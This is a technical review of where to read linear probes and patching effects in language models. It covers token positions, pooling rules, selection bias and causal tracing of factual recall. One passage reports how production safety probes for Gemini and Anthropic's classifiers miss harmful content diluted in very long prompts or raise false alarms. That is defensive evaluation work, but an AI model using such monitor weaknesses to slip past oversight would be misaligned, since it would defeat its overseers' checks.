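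A 2026 result shows that information related to truth can also be read after the end of the statement. Gilg and colleagues took 500 true and 500 false statements that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B had both judged correctly three times out of three, and applied a probe at the end-of-turn marker. The mean scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. This is impressive for a probe trained to predict how much the model favours a task, with no labels for truth. Gilg and colleagues didn't test the full stop, so a probe there might do better still.

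### Near the end against the first token

Prottasha and colleagues report the largest gap between positions. To support their theorem that later vectors hold more information, they trained linear classifiers to predict task labels from single tokens at layers 15 and 23. At layer 23, accuracy was 82–90% for a token near the end, depending on the task, and 47–57% for the first token. Layer 15 showed the same pattern with slightly lower scores.

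Most of this gap follows from the causal mask, which prevents the first token from attending to later ones. If the task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a probe on the first token can use only the opening word, or a marker that is the same in every prompt. An accuracy of 47–57% is about chance for a two-way task with balanced labels. The comparison therefore gives little guidance on where to probe once the model has processed the whole text.

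The sweep included two more tokens, but the paper describes their positions inconsistently. Prottasha and colleagues list the four positions as position 1 and the 10th, 20th and 30th tokens from the end, and call them Token-1 to Token-4. They then describe Token-4, which scored highest of the four, as the closest to the end, although their list puts it further from the end than Token-2 and Token-3. If the list is right, the 30th token from the end did better than the 10th, which is the opposite of what the theorem predicts. If the description is right, the best token's distance from the end is unknown. The list also omits the final position, although the theorem was meant to justify using that position in one variant of their fine-tuning method. Vectors pooled over many tokens scored 1 to 3 percentage points higher than Token-4.

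A sweep is more informative if it starts at the last token of the text and moves forward. Every position from there on has access to the whole text, so differences in probe results between these positions come from where the model has moved the information.

### Neighbours at the turn boundary

Gilg and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind. To measure how much a model favours each task, they offered it pairs of tasks in random order, recorded which one it chose, and fitted the task scores that best explained its choices. They then gave the model one task at a time and trained probes to predict that task's score.

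Gilg and colleagues compared four options: the end-of-turn marker, the role marker, the final newline, and an average over the tokens of the task itself. On Gemma-3-27B, the three turn-boundary tokens came within 0.01 of one another in correlation, and the average was visibly worse. In a sweep over 20 layers, the role marker peaked at a correlation of 0.835 at layer 29, and the end-of-turn marker peaked at 0.825 at layer 32. On Qwen-3.5-122B, where they did not test the average, the role marker and the final newline did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker. They chose the end-of-turn marker for Gemma and the final newline for Qwen.

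A difference of 0.01 in correlation between two positions is too small to justify preferring one. At layer 32, the correlation on validation data ranged from 0.862 to 0.870 when only the strength of the penalty on large weights changed. On a test set of 1,000 tasks, a correlation near 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.01. The uncertainty about the difference is smaller because both positions are scored on the same tasks, but a single sweep can hardly establish which is better.

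Gilg and colleagues conclude that the position matters little because the probes all find essentially the same direction from about layer 26 on. The similarities they plot support only part of this. At both the role marker and the end-of-turn marker, probes from neighbouring layers in this range point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones). But these similarities compare layers at one position, so they don't show that the two positions share a direction. Testing that would require comparing the role marker's probe with the end-of-turn marker's, or applying one marker's probe to the other's activations.

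The sweep also leaves out the most obvious comparison, the last token of the task. An average over all the task's tokens includes many early ones, where the model had processed only a few words of the task, so it can do worse than the turn boundary even if the last token does as well or better.

### A study where the last content token won

Rios-Sialer and colleagues made that comparison by accident. They wanted to know where Qwen3-4B represents the difference between short-term and long-term options. Each prompt contained a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term answer. For example, "Organizational focus should be on" could continue with "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". The probe had to classify the answer as short-term or long-term.

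Their first script took the last token of the prompt. In Qwen's chat template this is a newline after the word "assistant", the same in every prompt. When they noticed this, they moved the probe to the last token of the answer text, directly before the end-of-turn marker:

| | Final newline | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best layer | about 93% | 99.2% |
| Length of the mean-difference vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

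The mean-difference vector is the average activation for long-term answers minus the average for short-term ones. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the old vector as "essentially normalized noise", which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 93%. A short vector means only that the two averages are close together, and a probe can still separate the two kinds of answer if the spread at the template token is also small. Length matters more for steering, because at the same strength α the new vector moves the activations almost 12 times as far.

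The gain in accuracy is also uncertain because the test set was small. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts and kept a fifth of the pairs for testing, with both members of a pair always on the same side of the split. That leaves 120 test prompts, so 99.2% accuracy means one error. If they scored the newline on the same prompts, 93% means about eight errors. The last content token is probably better for this task, but the evidence is a difference of about seven prompts.

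### Concept or wording

A probe on the last token of the answer has access to the word itself. A probe on the newline does not, and would perform at chance if trained on the embeddings alone. "Troubleshooting" suggests a short-term answer and "development" a long-term one, whatever came before. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report about 80% accuracy on the last token at the lowest layer they probed, where the vector is still largely the token's own embedding. The label is therefore largely predictable from the last word, with little or no help from the rest of the prompt.

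Accuracy rises steadily from layer to layer, which suggests that the model adds something and that the 99.2% at layer 26 doesn't come from the wording alone. But some of the six-point advantage over the newline may come from the word itself, and the study's two controls don't rule this out.

The first control retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. This shows that the probes weren't simply memorising or benefiting from a flaw in the split. Rios-Sialer and colleagues take it as evidence of a real temporal concept, but shuffling also breaks the link between "development" and "long-term", so a probe that relied entirely on final words would fall to 50% too.

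The second control is better. The probe was trained on answers without any words for time and tested on a different set that used them explicitly, such as "Products we can ship this quarter" against "Technologies that matter in 20 years". At layer 26, accuracy stayed above 95%. A probe that had memorised a list of final words would have failed. However, accuracy on the new set stayed close to the original accuracy at every layer, presumably including the lowest. If a probe transfers that well where the vector holds little more than one word, then the embeddings of words like "development" and "years" must already have something in common. That overlap may also explain part of the transfer at layer 26.

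A more direct check would be to use different final words in the training and test sets, or to end every answer with the same word. Another option is to put a full stop after each answer and probe there, as Marks and Tegmark did. The full stop comes right after the content but has the same embedding in every prompt.

Turn-boundary tokens don't solve the problem completely, because attention can copy cues such as the topic of the prompt to them. Gilg and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 as early as layer 2, where a model has probably computed little more than what a task is about. At layer 32, they trained a probe on the end-of-turn vectors, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The later probes were almost as accurate as the first on tasks like those in the training set, but their accuracy collapsed on topics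 they hadn't seen. The end-of-turn marker therefore holds many features that predict the model's preferences only within familiar topics. Testing on familiar topics alone couldn't have distinguished these features from the direction that generalises.

When they trained their main probe on 13 topics and tested it on the 14th, the correlation fell only from 0.867 to 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 on Qwen. Scoring every position in a sweep this way gives a fairer comparison, because topic cues no longer raise a position's score.

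The preference study and the temporal study also probe for different kinds of information, which may explain their results better than any general rule about late tokens. The label in the temporal study describes a piece of text in the prompt, so a person could assign it from the text alone, and all the information needed to determine it is available by the last word of the answer. In the preference study, Gilg and colleagues predict what the model itself would choose, which the text does not state and which is needed mainly when the model is about to respond.

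Rios-Sialer and colleagues have evidence for this distinction within a single model, Qwen3-4B. The final content token was the better place to read a property of the text, whereas the model's own choice between an earlier and a later reward became clear only at the end of the turn boundary.

They also planted errors in chains of mathematical reasoning and probed the turn-boundary tokens for them. A probe could predict the number of errors accumulated in the chain with 95% accuracy, but it was only 74% accurate at predicting whether a particular step was corrupted. The two tasks may not be equally hard, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results fit the idea that these tokens hold a summary of the prompt more reliably than its details, much as the last token of a name represents the thing named better than the name's spelling.

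### Choosing the position on separate data

Anyone who tries many positions and reports the best one will overestimate how good it is. Suppose a researcher trains probes at 40 layers and 10 positions for a property that the model doesn't represent at all. Each of the 400 probes has a true accuracy of 50%, and the researcher tests each on 200 items. By chance, the measured accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

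√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. If the 400 results are independent, the highest will lie about 2.97 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best probe will therefore show an accuracy of about 60.5%. Taken alone, a result that far above chance would look highly significant.

The expected best score depends on the number of probes and the size of the test set:

| Independent probes at chance | 100 test items | 200 test items | 1,000 test items |
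|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| 40 | 60.8% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| 400 | 64.8% | 60.5% | 54.7% |

Real probes tend to make the same mistakes, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and all the probes are tested on the same items. Four hundred correlated probes might behave like 40 independent ones, in which case the expected best score on 200 items is 57.6% instead of 60.5%, which is still above the 50% chance level.

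Reporting only the best layer also inflates the accuracy of probes that work. Suppose every probe at two positions has a true accuracy of 80%. With 200 test items, measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the researcher reports the best of ten layers at the first position but tries only one at the second, and the ten results are independent, the first position will appear about 4.4 points better on average. A fair comparison needs the same number of layers at each position, or a layer fixed in advance.

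This kind of luck can't account for the 99.2% in the temporal study, which is much too far from chance. It matters more when several positions score within a point of each other, as on Gemma's turn boundary, because the position with the highest score in a sweep may be there only because of chance variation in the test set.

The remedy is to fit the probes on one part of the data, choose the layer and position on a second, and measure the chosen probe's accuracy on a third. In the example with 400 useless probes, the winner's accuracy would drop back to 50% on average in the third part. Gilg and colleagues did this by picking the layer and position on held-out tasks, then evaluating the chosen probe on different tasks and a fresh set of the model's choices.

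They were less strict with steering. They chose the layer using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the effect on 150 pairs, but they disclose that two pairs appeared in both sets and that 38 of the 150 contained a task from the first set. They also chose which range of steering strengths to show after looking at the results. Neither matters much for an effect as large as theirs, from about 1% to 99% of choices, but either could matter for a difference of a few points.

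A study by You and colleagues of when models ask an expert for help separated selection from testing more strictly. It used patching rather than probing, but the same problem arises because the strongest of many patches also looks stronger than it is. In each of three models, they tried eight layers at three positions (the number that states the cost of help, the end of the terms, and the final position), using 128 questions from one collection. They then fixed one layer for the cost number and one for the final position, and tested these on 512 questions from another collection. To pass, a patch had to shift the decision in the same direction as before, and the reverse patch had to shift it the other way, after a correction for the number of tests. Of 36 comparisons, 18 passed, and the strongest results of the first round would not have shown which ones.

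If there isn't enough data for a third part, a researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole sweep, and record the best score, then do this many times. The recorded scores show how high the best score gets by chance, and they account for the correlation between the probes. The average score over all the shuffled probes wouldn't reveal the inflation, because it stays near 50% however many positions the sweep covers.

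## Reading from many positions at once

Researchers can pool activations from several token positions instead of choosing one, but results are mixed in the studies described so far. Pooling did best in the sweep by Prottasha and colleagues and worst in the one by Gilg and colleagues. Whether it helps depends largely on the length of the text and on whether the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens or spread across all of them.

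### Mean, max and attention pooling

At one fixed layer, let h_1 to h_T be the vectors over a text of T tokens. A linear probe gives each token a score, s_t = w · h_t + b. The two simplest ways to turn these into one score S for the text are

mean: S = (s_1 + … + s_T) / T

max: S = max(s_1, …, s_T)

Averaging the token vectors and then applying a linear probe gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores, because the probe is linear. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the per-token scores, which also yields a heat map of scores over the text. The order does matter when taking the maximum. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value in each dimension before applying a probe, so the pooled vector can mix values from many tokens and may not resemble any vector the model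 computed.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists a compromise called the max of rolling means, which averages the scores within every window of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

An attention probe learns how much each token should count:

α_t = exp(q · h_t) / [exp(q · h_1) + … + exp(q · h_T)]

S = α_1 (v · h_1) + … + α_T (v · h_T) + b

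Training jointly fits q, which sets the weights, and v, which sets what each token contributes. If q is zero, every weight is 1/T and the probe is a mean probe. If q · h_t is much higher for one token than for the rest, that token gets nearly all the weight. A probe with several heads has a separate q and v for each head and sums the heads' outputs.

### One strong token among 100

Suppose a probe's scores on ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every text has 100 tokens, all ordinary except for one token in each harmful text that scores 5. That token raises the harmful text's mean score by only 0.05. The means of harmless texts already vary with a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the two groups overlap heavily and scoring texts by their mean gives an AUROC of about 0.64. A harmful text's maximum score is at least 5, while the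 maximum of 100 ordinary scores averages about 2.5 and hardly ever reaches 5, so scoring texts by their maximum gives an AUROC of almost 1.

If the probe wrongly gives a score of 6 to one token in a harmless text, perhaps a rare name or a stray piece of code, the max ranks this text above the harmful one, while the harmless text's mean rises by only 0.06. Long texts can also cause false alarms without any odd tokens. With a threshold of 4 on the max, ordinary scores cause false alarms in about 0.3% of harmless texts of 100 tokens, 27% of texts of 10,000 tokens, and practically every text of a million tokens.

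The mean does best when the evidence is weak but present everywhere. The table gives the AUROC for the strong token, placed at random, and for texts of 100 tokens in which every token scores slightly higher:

| How positive texts differ | One fixed position | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token scores 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Every token scores 0.3 higher | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

In the first column, a position is one noisy reading among many. In a real model, attention may already have gathered evidence from the whole text at the last token, in which case a probe on that token can do far better than the table shows.

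### When the last token is enough

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with mean and max pooling on three instruction-tuned models. The probes had to separate true from false answers to questions, and positive from negative reviews. The last token did significantly better in eight of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in none.

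The tally overstates the evidence for the last token. Six of the eight wins were against max pooling, for which Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction at the last token and then applied it to every token. As they acknowledge, these wins show only that a last-token direction doesn't transfer to other positions, and they didn't try a direction fitted across all positions. They did refit the direction for mean pooling, so that comparison is fairer, and the results were much closer. The last token won on truthfulness in two of the three models, by 0.016 and 0.013 in AUROC. Mean pooling was ahead on sentiment in all three, by 0.006 to 0.015, but these differences weren't significant after correction for the number of tests.

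Fitting a direction for max pooling is hard because the label usually belongs to the whole text. *Try training token-level probes*, a write-up of a short research sprint, reports that giving every token the label of its text worked badly, since the early tokens of a false statement don't show that it is false. The author then had a Claude model mark the exact words that made about 100 answers false, and trained a probe for Qwen2.5-0.5B on those labels. This probe mostly fired only on the false words. It also classified whole statements better than a mean probe, though the two had different test sets. The dataset was tiny, and the new probe did not generalise well to statements in another format.

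*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 pooling rules on a wider range of properties, 17 in all, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. A hierarchical scheme based on windows had the highest average AUROC, at 0.780. Mean pooling averaged 0.770, slightly ahead of the last token at 0.764 and an element-wise or token-level max rule at 0.748.

 Since every rule in the benchmark must produce a vector, the max here is presumably the element-wise kind.

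The 0.006 gap between the mean and the last token is not consistent across models. The last token was ahead on Llama-3.1-8B (0.777 to 0.767), and the mean was ahead on Mistral-7B (0.768 to 0.751). Agarwal also chose each model's layer by how well mean pooling performed, which gives the mean a small advantage. The choice of rule matters more for properties of medium difficulty, where the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11.

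The disagreement may be partly due to where the text stops. Agarwal cut most passages to 300–500 tokens, so the last token can be any word in the middle of a sentence. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the last token did well on true and false answers, which were not cut off, while the mean was slightly ahead on reviews, which were cut after 120 words. Their own explanation, that sentiment runs through the whole review, fits the results equally well.

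An attention probe can learn either to average over positions or to read only the last token, so it should make choosing between them unnecessary. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this on two small models from 2024, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Its probe adds a learned term to each token's attention score that grows with the token's position, so a steep enough slope puts all the weight on the last token. Mean probes beat last-token probes on one collection of classification datasets, but last-token probes beat mean probes on another, called Neurons-In-A-Haystack. On the first collection, attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while those with one head had mixed results. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though an attention probe can reproduce a last-token probe. Training may therefore not find the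 best rule that a probe can represent.

### A short passage in a long text

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, tested how well probes detect evidence located in one place in a document. They inserted personal data into about half of a set of long documents, cut them all to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to detect the insertion. An MLP probe on a single vector classified 72% of 100 test documents correctly. A MultiMax probe, which sums the highest token score from each of ten heads, classified all 100 correctly.

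Zhang and colleagues present this as a limit of last-token probes, but they describe the losing probe's input as a mean-pooled vector. If the input was a mean, the result reflects the dilution shown in the worked example. If it was the last token, the activation at the end of the document apparently held no clear sign of the personal data, which is unsurprising because nobody had asked about personal data. The probes also differed in layer as well as position, since the MLP probe read the last layer and MultiMax read a middle one.

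Their main experiments do use the last token, though still at the last layer. These are the ranges over three Qwen3.5 models:

| Task | Last-token MLP | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user contradict the system prompt? | 77.7–81.7% | 91.3–93.5% |
| Is the reasoning branched or linear? | 73.0–76.5% | 81.5–87.0% |
| Is the prompt unsafe? | 73.3–75.0% | 77.8–80.5% |
| Does the reasoning go round in circles? | 87.5–89.5% | 87.0–89.5% |

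Pooling made no difference for circular reasoning, perhaps because a model stuck in a loop is often still in it at the last token. Pooling's advantage on unsafe prompts disappeared when Zhang and colleagues applied the Qwen3.5-9B probes to a different collection of prompts. MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, the same as the last-token probe.

AI companies face the long-text problem on a larger scale when they use probes to monitor deployed models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested pooling rules for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's researchers trained most of the probes and set all the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on long ones, which in the harmless set averaged over 900,000 tokens:

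| Pooling rule | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Max of rolling attention-weighted means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

As in the worked example, the mean dilutes evidence in a long prompt, while a single odd token can dominate the max. The attention probe also dilutes evidence in long prompts, because its weights must add up to 1. If q · h_t is 10 higher for one token than for all the others, that token gets 99.6% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 2.2% among a million. Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling rule for further experiments. It computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, so prompt length no longer dilutes the evidence,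 and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain max. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also smooths over neighbouring tokens. In training, its linear probe averages the scores in a sliding window, and the loss gives most weight to the positions where the probe's harm scores are highest. In use, the window is replaced by an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average, so the system needs to store only one number. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used a separate classifier model instead of a probe, and scored the text by the highest probability of harm so far. Taking the maximum suits a monitor that can stop a reply midway but can't take back what the user has already seen. However, it makes training less stable,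 because only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient, so Anthropic combined it with a rule that trains on every token.

### Evidence spread over filler tokens

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which no single position is informative. The study placed about 100 irrelevant filler tokens between each question and its answer, using the same sequence for every question. Animal names made Qwen3-235B clearly better at counting the variables in a piece of code, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little.

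A probe could predict the correct answer from the average over all the filler positions, but not from a single filler position. At layer 75, the probe on the average reached 70.0% accuracy with animal names as filler, compared with 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler (chance is 20%). Animal names were ahead at every reported layer from 15 onwards, so their lead isn't specific to layer 75. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 questions, which would give the 15-point gap between animal names and Fibonacci numbers a standard error of about 5.5 points.

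Patching showed a similar contrast between one position and the whole span. Baherwani and colleagues copied vectors from a donor run with animal names into a recipient run with Fibonacci numbers, and measured how much of the difference in performance this recovered. Patching one position recovered nothing meaningful, while patching the whole span recovered over 90% at layers 0 to 30, 54% at layer 50, and a negative percentage from layer 70 onward.

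The high figures in the early layers follow largely from the design, because replacing the whole span near the bottom of the network is almost the same as replacing the words themselves. They are therefore little help in locating the useful computation. The decline after layer 30 is more informative, since it suggests that attention has by then begun to move the relevant information out of the span. It is also uncertain whether any computation on the question happens at the filler positions. In a separate test on multiplication, filler improved accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it.

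### Prompts that make the last token summarise

Instead of pooling, researchers can change the prompt so that the model gathers the information at the final position. A method called PromptEOL wraps a text in a frame such as `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "`. The model's next token should be a one-word summary, so the vector at the final position has to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence. Without the frame, that vector mainly serves to predict how the text continues.

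Mantha (2026) measured the effect of a one-word frame on frozen language models in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*. The system computes one vector for the question and one for each option, passes them through small trained networks, and picks the option closest to the question. With the 3-billion-parameter model Granite-4.2-3B, the frame raised validation accuracy from 37.5% to 50.1% at the same layer and learning rate. Chance is about 25%, and each figure comes from a single training run.

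Asking for a single word may not be the main reason the prompt helped. A frame that only added "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" both after it and before each option reached 47.1%. At half the model's depth, the same frame reached only 37.0%, so the final position became useful only in later layers. Mantha's best results, 42% to 46% on the test set, also came from reading several layers and using a lower learning rate, so they weren't due to the prompt alone.

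Framing the text with a prompt that calls for a summary also changes what the model computes. A probe at the end of that prompt shows what information the model can collect when prompted to summarise, which may differ from what the last token holds when the model processes the same text in ordinary use.

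## What patching finds when activations are swapped position by position

Probes and pooled readouts show where information can be read, but the model may not use it there. Researchers run a patching sweep to find the positions that affect the answer. They patch one position at one layer, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every combination of position and layer.

### One sweep, step by step

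Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" as an example. It has nine tokens, and the first four ("The", "Space", "Need", "le") name the subject. A sweep goes like this:

1. Make a matched pair. The donor is the prompt as it stands. The recipient is the same prompt with a damaged subject, here with random noise added to the embeddings of the four subject tokens. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the donor run and 0.001 in the recipient run.
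2. Run the donor once and save the vector at every layer and position.
3. Run the recipient again, but replace one vector, say the one over "le" after layer 10, with the saved one.
4. Score the patch with the normalised effect, here in probabilities. If the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.462, the effect is (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every cell, and plot the scores as a grid of layers and tokens.

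In a 28-layer model such as GPT-J, this prompt needs 9 × 28 = 252 patched runs. Researchers usually average the maps from many prompts.

The scores in a map don't add up to 1. Suppose attention copies everything the model knows about the Space Needle from "le" to "of" at layer 18. Then the vector over "le" before layer 18 and the vector over "of" after it can each restore nearly the whole answer, because they hold the same information at different stages. Adding the two scores would count that information twice. A map is better read as a route that information takes than as a division of credit between positions.

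### Two sites in factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known map of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method they called causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completes correctly, and added noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, leaving about 18.6 percentage points for patching to recover.

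Two regions stood out. One, the "early site", was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The other, the "late site", was at the final position in the last layers. The late site has to exist because the model reads its answer from there, so the early site was the new finding. Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately, ten layers at a time:

| Restored in the noised run | Position | Points recovered |
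|---|---|---|
| One whole vector, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Final position | 8.0 |

A single vector at the early site recovered nearly half of the loss. An appendix gives a figure that implies 6.5 points instead of 8.7. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact raised the gain at the last subject token to about 11 points, but some of that increase comes from picking the highest of many scores.

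Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the final position.

The last subject token was also the last token with noise, so the early site might have been an artefact of where the noise stopped. To check, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The strong effects weakened somewhat but stayed at the last subject token.

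Some facts don't follow the average. When the model recalls that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows". In both cases the first word is enough to identify the company.

### What moves to the final position

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the step between the two sites in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen tokens, rather than replacing vectors, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This shows in which layers information travels directly to the final position, whereas causal tracing identifies vectors that can restore an answer.

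Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. In "Beats Music is owned by", the final position therefore receives what the prompt asks for (an owner) in earlier layers and the information about Beats Music in later ones. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

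Meng and colleagues' map could not have shown the first of these steps, because they corrupted only the subject and left the words of the relation the same in both runs.

Geva and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to the last subject token's vector to see what it contains. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in an upper layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject, far more than at the other positions they tested. The early site thus seems to hold many facts about the subject, from which the later layers select the one that matches the relation.

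### Disputes about the early site

Meng and colleagues used their map to choose which MLP layer to edit when changing a fact. Hase and colleagues used 652 facts in GPT-J to test whether the tracing effect predicts how well an edit works. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the layers usually edited, yet editing layer 6 worked almost perfectly. At that layer, a fact's tracing effect and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). Across several layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

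This is strong evidence against using a patching map to decide which weights to edit. It is much weaker evidence about token positions, since Hase and colleagues took the highest effect over all tokens at each layer. The last subject token could be the right position even if the layer with the highest score is the wrong one to edit.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on newer models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled into the same architecture, early attention outputs at that token mattered more. Choe and colleagues focused on the last subject token from the start and used only 100 facts per model, so their study is a better test of which component matters than of which position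 does.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds the same two sites in four masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Such models normally have no causal mask, so the activation at the first token of a name could contain information about the whole name as easily as the activation at the last. The causal mask therefore may not be the only reason for the early site. The mask could still be an indirect reason if a diffusion model was initialized from the weights of a decoder-only model, as some are.

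### Noise or a different name

Researchers can damage the recipient by adding noise or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, patching the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swapped names. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

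Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. They tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". On ordinary prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name to the final position put an average attention weight of 0.58 on that name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the weight was split between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

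The higher peak may also be partly due to noise removing more information. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both famous European landmarks, so a patch between them has to transfer only what distinguishes the two. Noise also removes much of what they have in common, so a patch has more to restore. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever possible and keeping noise for cases without a suitable replacement of the same length, though they don't claim that results with noise are illusory.

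### The scale can favour one position

The choice of metric also changed which position looked important. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Recipient made by | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping names | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

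When the corrupted prompt uses swapped names, patching the last subject token has a much larger effect on probability than patching the middle tokens, but only a slightly larger effect on logit difference. When the prompt is corrupted with noise instead, patching the last subject token has a smaller effect on logit difference than patching the middle tokens.

The softmax can make the gap between two positions' patching effects larger in probability than in logits. Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 1%. Patching one position raises its logit by 1, and patching another raises it by 4, with all other logits unchanged. The probabilities become 2.7% and 35.5%. The second effect is four times as large as the first in logits but about 21 times as large in probability. Mapping the effects in probability therefore makes the strongest position stand out more and can hide weaker ones.

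Probability can also hide positions where patching makes the correct answer less likely. If the recipient gives the correct answer a probability of 3%, a harmful patch can lower it by at most 3 percentage points, while the logit can keep falling. For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda's later advice to check the two answers' logits separately also applies here.

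### What the pair leaves unchanged

Like any single patch, a sweep can only find information that differs between the two runs, so the map depends on which token the recipient changes. In the sentence about John and Mary, suppose the recipient replaces the second "John" with "Mary". The two runs are identical before that word, so every earlier position has an effect of exactly 0, including the first "Mary", even though the model has to get the name from there. The map shows how the model registers which name occurs twice, but not where it stores the names.

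Changing the first "John" and the first "Mary" to other names makes it possible to trace the names themselves. With this change, Zhang and Nanda found all three known name-copying heads at the final position with almost every technique. They had missed most of these heads when they changed the second "John". They advise trying several changes when a prompt has more than one key token.

### Single layers and windows

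Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP outputs at a time because restoring a single one had almost no effect. An effect plotted at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22, so the plot can't show which of those layers matters.

Windows can also make a peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or a window may keep damaged information from re-entering between the patched layers. Zhang and Nanda suggest starting with single layers and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

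When a patch covers a window of layers, it is still clear which token position was patched, but the size of the window matters when comparing positions. The effect of patching ten layers at one token is not comparable to the effect of patching one layer at another, because these are different interventions.

### Restoring and damaging

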